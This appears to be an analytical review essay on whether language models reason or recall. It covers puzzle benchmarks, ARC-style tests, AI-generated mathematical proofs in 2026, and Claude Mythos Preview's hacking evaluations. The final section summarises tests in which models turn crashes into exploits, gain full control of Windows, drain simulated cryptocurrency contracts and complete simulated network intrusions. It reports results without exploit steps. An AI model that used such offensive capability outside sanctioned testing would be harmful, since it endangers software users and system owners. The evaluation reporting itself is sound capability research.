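To move n discs, a player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

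M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disc therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply for which Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, estimates that writing down a move takes about ten tokens:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of the 64,000-token budget |
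|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could have written out the solution for 13 discs or more within the output budget, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues dropped every case above 12 discs in their revised paper. Even 12 may be too many, because their prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution, and writing that list twice would exceed the budget.

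The limit can't explain the collapse at eight discs, since a model could write out all 255 moves about 25 times within the budget. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests instead that models choose to stop. In a replication on social media, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early probably accounts for some failures, but it wouldn't make the moves already written wrong. Apple's simulator found that the models typically made a wrong move around the 40th or 50th.

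### Unsolvable items and the use of tools

Lawsen's most damaging point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original study counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now report results only for puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say their conclusion stands because most models already fail with three pairs, which is solvable.

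*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, a reply by Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) of Pfizer, supports them on this but disputes their conclusion. In its tests, OpenAI's o4-mini without tools failed every nontrivial case of River Crossing, including the solvable puzzle with five pairs, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible".

When Khan and colleagues let o4-mini write and run code, it solved the river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. It changed its first plan after a simulation showed that the plan failed. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, also had tools but carried out a faulty plan without detecting the error. Khan and colleagues conclude that Apple had measured how well models execute steps through a restrictive interface, not how well they reason.

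Lawsen made a similar change to the Tower of Hanoi, asking several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the long list of moves was an obstacle. It is little evidence about recall, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that models have surely seen many times. Shojaee and colleagues give much the same reason for forbidding tools.

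The o4-mini result is harder to dismiss as recall because the model had to detect that its plan had failed, but it comes from only a handful of logged conversations. How much the ban on tools matters also depends on the claim being tested. A study of what a network can compute by writing text should exclude tools, but a company deciding whether to use a model for planning would normally allow them.

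### Whether the collapse could come from small slips

Khan and colleagues also argue that a model that knows the method will still make mistakes in a long list of moves, which is similar to LeCun's argument about compounding errors. They calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would solve the 13-disc puzzle only 44% of the time. They fault the Apple study for leaving out human baselines, without which nobody knows how often a person writing out 255 moves by hand would get them all right.

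But at 99.99% accuracy per move, a model would finish eight discs 97% of the time, so the error rate must have been much higher to cause the collapse. A constant error rate doesn't fit the results either. If attempts at eight discs typically go wrong around the 45th move, the error rate is about 2% per move. A model with that rate would complete five discs only about 53% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. Random token choice isn't the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier when it always picked the most probable token.

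Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, have a better explanation along these lines. They propose that at each step the network pays a little attention to the wrong tokens. When the text consists of many similar tokens, such as digits, these small errors tend to push in the same direction and build up. The model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

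accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant, independent slip rate, using invented values that make the two agree at 100 moves:

| Moves | Errors that build up (r = 0.0001) | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Under this formula, accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks, then falls steeply as tasks get longer. On a graph, the drop looks like a sudden failure of reasoning, although the underlying errors grow smoothly.

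To test the idea, Raju and Netrapalli gave Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 a Tower of Hanoi with ten discs and shuffled the discs' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. They also gave the models a simple rule, which was to write the move number in binary and move the disc that corresponds to the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The models' accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and it followed the formula.

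This weakens the argument that a collapse in performance shows reliance on recall, because the models did badly even where they had a rule to apply and little to remember. It doesn't prove that they would otherwise reason well. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, and this one failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, apparently because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted again when the prompt made the model follow one method throughout. Switching methods with length suggests a collection of partial rules rather than a general procedure for addition.

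### Shortcuts on visual puzzles

The puzzles in Apple's study test whether a model can carry out many steps. A group at the Santa Fe Institute that includes Melanie Mitchell studied whether models can work out a rule from a few examples. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The rules involve simple ideas such as "inside" or "above", and the designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people.

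Models improved quickly on these puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much worse than people. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 got 77% of 480 test grids right, compared with 73% for people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) then examined whether the models had found the intended rules. The researchers had each model state its rule along with its answer, and they classified the rules by hand.

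The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and the digits were meant to be arbitrary. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule worked on the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In other puzzles, rules of this kind happened to give the right answer.

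When o3 had access to tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. People also saw coloured images rather than digits, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts with digits.

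When the models received images, accuracy understated how much they understood, rather than overstating it as it had with text. With tools, o3 produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time.

These shortcuts are evidence against humanlike abstraction, but they aren't evidence of recall. A rule about sorting shapes by colour number is unlikely to come from memory. The model seems to have inferred it from the examples, which were so few that several rules could fit. A rule that fits the examples may still fail on the next case, as Gemini's did.

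### What newer models have and haven't met

The Santa Fe group also tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, on altered puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two well-known benchmarks in the same format. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&" but kept the rules and grids otherwise the same. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

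The next-token account predicts this drop, because the model has probably seen many such puzzles written in digits. But GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its score on the first benchmark, which would be surprising if it had only memorised the usual notation. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Strings of punctuation may also split into awkward tokens, which could make the grids harder to read regardless of familiarity.

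In a larger test from November 2026, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC and checked 1,600 of them by hand. They tested only reasoning models with public parameters, which averaged 54% on the original puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Contamination could explain part of the gap, since the originals have been public since 2023, but some of the new puzzles may also be harder.

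Each new puzzle had ten test grids, so the researchers could check whether a model applied its rule consistently. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%. If its average accuracy of 63% per grid had applied independently to every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. So it seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and only a partial one for many others. Three examples may be too few to learn the full rule. A small network trained on the puzzles themselves solved all ten grids in 2% of them with three examples of each, and in 58% with 24.

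Mondorf and colleagues also found that in the middle and later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar internal representations even when the grids looked different. This suggests that the model represents the operation and not only the appearance of the grid. The researchers haven't yet shown that the model uses these representations to find its answers.

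Leading models from 2026 still rely on familiar tasks when given wholly unfamiliar ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how they play new video games without instructions. In one game based on mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake in another game by committing to a wrong theory. People also compare new games with old ones, so the evidence against GPT-5.5 is its failure to act on the right idea.

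Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Apple's four puzzles on the leading models of 2026. Sébastien Bubeck said that OpenAI's models no longer have the problem but gave no data, though he told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the results. If a current model solved ten discs without tools, that would refute the idea of a fixed limit at eight, but not Kambhampati's view, since he expects the limit to move. Developers may also have trained on these puzzles since the paper made them famous. A more informative rerun would shuffle the labels, as Raju and Netrapalli did, and have people write out the same moves for comparison.

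## How new mathematical proofs by AI are interpreted

When researchers alter an old puzzle to test a model, they can't be sure that the model never trained on something similar. Open problems avoid much of this difficulty, as zero-day vulnerabilities do in software, because a model can't have memorised a whole proof that nobody had written. In 2026 AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the most famous one.

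### What an open problem rules out

The argument that a new proof shows more than retrieval requires that no earlier solution exists, which is hard to establish. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Smithsonian Magazine, however, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that listed the problems, explained that he marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. Finding those papers was useful, but the model retrieved the solutions rather than deriving them.

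Even when a problem has no known solution, the mathematical literature may contain the parts of one. A model trained on that literature has encountered a huge number of methods and intermediate results, which it can combine into a new proof. Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval can account for this if it allows loose enough recombination. But mathematicians also build proofs from known parts, so the use of such parts isn't enough to show that a model doesn't reason. It is more informative to ask how closely the parts were related to the problem and who or what chose them.

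### Four results from 2026

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. The best arrangement known until this year was a rescaled grid with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May an OpenAI model proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. A fixed number, however small, eventually beats a term that shrinks to nothing.

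OpenAI (2026) attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model that had no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Erdős's construction used numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems and used tools well known to algebraic number theorists to show that suitable systems exist. Apparently nobody had connected these tools to the problem before, and the experts were surprised that they had any bearing on distances in a plane.

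The problem may also have suited AI. Most experts had tried to prove Erdős right, and few would have followed such a tedious route to a counterexample without some sign that it would work. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to the companion paper, told Scientific American that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI proved that they can break down and produce infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported the same month that about 10,000 agents, copies of a model working with tools, found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century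 for a single agent.

OpenAI verified its 166-page paper in Lean in 17 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. Cook starts from a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long. He calls this a saving of four orders of magnitude, but he compares hours of human labour with elapsed time, so the saving in total work was smaller if many agents shared the job.

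A proof that Lean accepts may also differ from the one in the paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds because Lean checked a proof of it, but someone who studies the paper is studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

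The originality of the Navier–Stokes proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI tackled the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied the allegations. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the method, which can be the hardest part of a proof, and the agents carried it out. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces Buckmaster and Alpöge's work to a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

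In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in "New Math from OpenAI" that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to the Xena Project, a blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code.

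The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that every whole number x has an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. This predicts about 78,630 primes up to a million, and the actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the gap between the predicted and actual counts up to any number n stays within roughly √n, ignoring slowly growing factors. For a million, √n is 1,000 and the gap is about 130.

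On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof adapts an argument by Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for another kind of number system by counting certain points several times over. There is no obvious way to do this with ordinary whole numbers. The plan was to imitate each repeat with a construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested using a chain of √X of them for a sum running up to X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians. He also admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, so Claude was doing more than filling in the details of his plan.

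Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that Alpöge's timeline starts with an argument OpenAI had published on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Within six weeks, one AI system's result had become part of another's.

Alpöge published no written proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

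1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts have vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not an altered one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it, and two of these come with their own proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

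Sutherland (2026) also reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude's proof relies on no extra assumption.

The four results differ a good deal in what they say about a model working alone:

| Result | What did the work | Known human part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | One general-purpose model | Choice of problem | Outside mathematicians |
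| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Disputed | Lean |
| October release | One unreleased model, mostly one prompt per problem | Choice of problems | Proof code for about 45% of papers |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude and Alpöge | Expert steering | Lean and several other checkers |

### A guesser plus a checker

A sceptic can accept all of these proofs and still say that the model only guesses. On this reading, it produces proof-like text until something valid turns up by luck, and a person or a program such as Lean identifies it. This reading is most plausible where checking is quick. In July, for instance, an Anthropic model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the result had been verified by the next morning.

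If each attempt gives a valid proof with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of attempts until the first success is

1/p

If p is one in a million, the checker has to go through about a million attempts on average to find a correct proof. That is only enough to get about twenty either/or choices right by flipping a coin, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Getting a hundred such choices right would take about 10³⁰ attempts on average, far more than anyone could run. A long proof surely has more than twenty points where a wrong choice ruins it, so a model that finds a correct proof within about a million attempts must be getting most of those choices right by some means much better than chance.

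The calculation changes if a checker can test each step separately. Twenty either/or choices then take about 40 attempts, because each needs two on average and a wrong guess means redoing only that step. This is a realistic way to use Lean, which can check an intermediate result as soon as a model has proved it. But Lean only establishes that the result is true, not that it helps prove the theorem, and a model could prove true but useless statements forever. The model or a person still has to choose which intermediate results to prove.

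OpenAI's October release allows a rough test of how small p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, could be. Epoch AI complains that most announced results have "a numerator without a denominator", because companies don't say how many problems they tried. In this release, the model tried about 4,000. With one attempt per problem and a p of one in a million, the expected number of successes would be 0.004, but the model had 372, or 9.3%.

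One prompt can conceal many attempts, however. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had Claude work on the Riemann hypothesis with little human help beyond encouragement. It didn't prove the hypothesis, though it did produce a new partial result. Along the way it tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 other copies of Claude, according to Scientific American. The formula for pass@k gives the success rate per attempt that would explain 9.3%, if for simplicity all 4,000 problems were equally hard:

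| Attempts behind each prompt | Success rate needed per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11 |
| 650 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 102,000 |
| 98,000 | 1 in a million |

For a success rate of one in a million to be right, OpenAI's system would have had to make about 98,000 full attempts at every problem. This is possible, but there is no public evidence that it did. The problems also varied in difficulty, and if the model had no chance at many of them, its success rate on the others must have been higher still. The count of 372 successes may be too high, since it includes partial progress and perhaps some answers already in the literature. If only half of the successes were genuine, the required success rate would fall by about half, which hardly matters here.

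A system that tries and abandons 650 ideas in hidden attempts also has to recognise that those ideas failed. Unless it has a tool such as Lean to do this, the model checks them itself, and telling valid arguments from invalid ones is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

The same arithmetic counts much less against the guessing account of Navier–Stokes. If each of the 10,000 agents made one independent attempt an hour, they made 880,000 attempts. With a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt (p), the chance of at least one success was 59%. An hour is very little time to produce a 166-page argument, and the agents probably didn't all start from scratch each time. Still, one success from so many agents puts a much weaker lower limit on p than hundreds of successes from single prompts. The calculation barely applies to the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge kept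 redirecting the work.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

A proof that the proof checker Lean has accepted is valid even if the model was right for the wrong reasons, as Melanie Mitchell worries models may be. She makes a similar point about AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which relies on statistical associations that nobody understands but seems to work. She is concerned about a model's later answers, which may come with no checker. To trust those, she told Quanta Magazine, people need the model to reach them for good reasons.

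Mathematicians' experience with unchecked arguments partly supports her view. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses language models heavily in his research. His *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) describes pages of sensible mathematics built around one mistake, such as an unnoticed extra assumption. He asks two or three other models to attack a promising argument, but he doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation, because models tend to make related errors. Much of the reliability of AI mathematics comes from checking. Aaronson observed in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn.

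The results of 2026 fit Kambhampati's prediction that models will do well where checkers exist to verify their answers. Marcus (2026) makes a related argument in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses Alpöge's guidance and the dependence on Lean and Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that would be of little use in biology or business. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that didn't generalise to much else.

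Sébastien Bubeck responds that the unit distance model reasoned as a person would, without the proof checker Lean. That is a fair reply to the claim that every AI proof needs a checker, but it does not address Kambhampati's argument, which is about training. A model that works without a checker could still have acquired its skill from millions of checked attempts during training.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker than it seems because Deep Blue's programmers built it for chess, whereas OpenAI describes its unit distance model as general-purpose. Marcus is probably right that Claude would not have proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided in November, but most of the October results needed no such help. He also criticized the proof for being 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later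 called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, like Marcus, links the success to testability, but he draws a far more alarming conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. He and Marcus disagree about how much of importance people can test.

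Yudkowsky also argues that AI companies could not have chosen the Riemann hypothesis after the fact because it was easy for machines, since people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Forecasters did not expect it to be solved so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Williams still thinks models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and yet struggle to plan a wedding.

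### Whether a proof that nobody understands is enough

Some of the fiercest objections to these results concern the purpose of mathematics, and would apply even if everyone agreed that the models reason perfectly. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but complained that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

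In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and question whether the result should be called a proof. They hold that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give insight into why the theorem is true. Such a proof has a special advantage over other evidence, because a mathematician can in principle check it without trusting anyone. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted 17 million lines lacks that advantage, since they are trusting a report.

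By the formal definition, which goes back to David Hilbert, a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The definition does not require insight. By that standard, Alpöge's file is a proof, and a more complete one than almost anything in a journal. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, remarks that to his knowledge no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article written strictly in Hilbert's system. Mathematicians have long praised the formal standard but worked by the human one, and they could ignore the difference as long as the same document met both well enough.

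A proof that people can read may still be wrong, though. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours. Although people could read the draft, they could not yet rely on it as they could on Alpöge's proof, which they were unable to read.

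Idrissi's middle position seems right. He thinks knowing that a statement is true has value, sometimes enormous, whether or not the proof explains why. But if an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see why the answer was true, he would consider the work unfinished.

AI proofs can become part of human understanding to varying degrees, although people have to do much of the work of interpreting them. Bloom asked whether the unit distance proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory has much more to offer there than they had suspected. Experts have also worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

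That work has begun for the full hypothesis. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

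## The claims about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and the evidence for them

Kambhampati's prediction that models will do well where checkers exist applies to hacking as well as mathematics, because a model can use tools such as AddressSanitizer to quickly check its guesses about memory errors. But a crash shows only that a program has a flaw, and many flaws are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier models at both finding and exploiting flaws. The evidence is much better for the claim about exploiting flaws than for the claim about finding them.

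### Finding a flaw and turning it into an attack

Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 20-character name but never checks how long the name is. A longer name will overwrite whatever is stored next to it, and the program may crash. Vulnerability discovery means noticing the missing check and confirming that it matters, usually with an input that crashes the program.

Exploit development means using that accident to control the program, for example to make it reveal a secret file or run the attacker's own code. This is usually much harder. Modern systems keep data at unpredictable addresses and run risky programs in a sandbox that limits what they can access, so an attacker may need to combine several flaws.

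Anthropic's own examples show that finding a flaw does not always give an attacker control of a machine. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library, but they think it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the kind of software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but failed to build a working exploit for it. The oldest flaw it found, a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, would let an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take it over.

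### Anthropic's tests in April

The most striking result in the announcement concerns exploit development alone. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found a set of crashes in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla had since fixed the flaws behind them. In the test, the models tried to turn these crashes into exploits that could run code of the attacker's choosing. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

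In the model's system card, a long report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic says the model made 250 attempts and almost every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes from those two flaws, full exploits fell from 72.4% of attempts to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that collects results from the card. That is about 11 exploits instead of 181. The original figure therefore mostly measures how reliably the model could exploit two particular flaws.

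Without the two easiest flaws, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. It exploited four distinct flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. However, the test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so attacking the complete browser would require more than succeeding in this test.

Another test covered both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The team ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where software takes in outside data) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

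| Worst result of a run | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview crashed the software a little more than twice as often as the earlier models. The difference at tier 5, the top tier, matters more, because neither earlier model reached it. Mythos Preview reached tier 5, which means complete control, at only one entry point in 700.

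Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but the team points out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so someone hoping for a similar find would need to budget for all thousand. If "several dozen" means about 40, the average was around $500 per finding, not counting the time people spent checking them.

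The announcement's largest claim, that the model had found thousands of additional serious flaws, was also the hardest to check. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some findings, it published cryptographic hashes, which will let anyone confirm later that the company already had a particular document but don't show that the document's contents are correct.

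### Whether a new flaw rules out memory

Carlini and colleagues conclude that a model's discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine", since it can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. The model could still be recalling a known type of flaw, and they more or less accept this. They write that there is a limited number of vulnerability classes and that the model builds its exploits from well-known techniques, but add that most human experts reuse known techniques too.

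Their concern about recall was justified. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some *known* flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. The argument for unknown flaws also has a small gap, because some of the flaws Anthropic later reported turned out to be known already. A model could have read about one of these if the earlier report was public.

Knowledge of bug types explains only part of how the model found the OpenBSD flaw. The flaw combined two textbook mistakes, a missing range check and an arithmetic overflow. The missing check was normally harmless. It became dangerous only because the overflow made two seemingly incompatible conditions true at once, and to see this the model had to work out how that particular code behaves. OpenBSD's developers, who are known for their attention to security, had missed the flaw for 27 years. Approximate retrieval can explain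 this case only if it includes working out how familiar mistakes interact in an unfamiliar program. Defining it that broadly makes the theory hard to refute, as with the mathematical proofs of 2026.

In at least one case, the technique itself may have been new. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For one of these flaws, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview built one that worked almost always. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had privately discussed the same plan with another exploit's author, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee says there was no public information about the technique. This is good evidence against recall, but only from a single case. In the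 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability".

Researchers can also rule out that a model is recalling a particular flaw by testing it on flaws that became public after its training data ends. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows. Each model received the software from before and after Microsoft's fix, a list of the differences, and Microsoft's short public notice, but not the source code. It had three attempts at each flaw, first to crash Windows and then to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

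| Model | Flaws used to crash Windows | Flaws used to gain full control |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

The models could use the fix to find the flaw, so this did not test unaided discovery. As on the crash ladder, the models had fairly similar success at causing crashes, but only one could go further. Mythos Preview's eight exploits cost about $2,000 each in computing fees. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those.

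Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test in which models also had to find the flaws. It used 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, whose flaws became public only after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to find and exploit the flaw in all 12 within eight attempts each. In simulation it took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Someone had already exploited each of these contracts in reality, so the model didn't have to deal with contracts without flaws.

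### Tests outside Anthropic

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model breaks into a small target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model could complete any task before April 2025.

Such challenges test one skill at a time, so the Institute also built a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and the Institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Neither model completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system.

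The Institute later received the newer version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners were using. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10, the same as the older Mythos version.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with one from about 26% to 88%. A small improvement per step could also double the success rate. If a run failed at its first mistake and every step were equally hard, 96.3% reliability per step would give 30% success over 32 steps, and 98.4% would give 60%.

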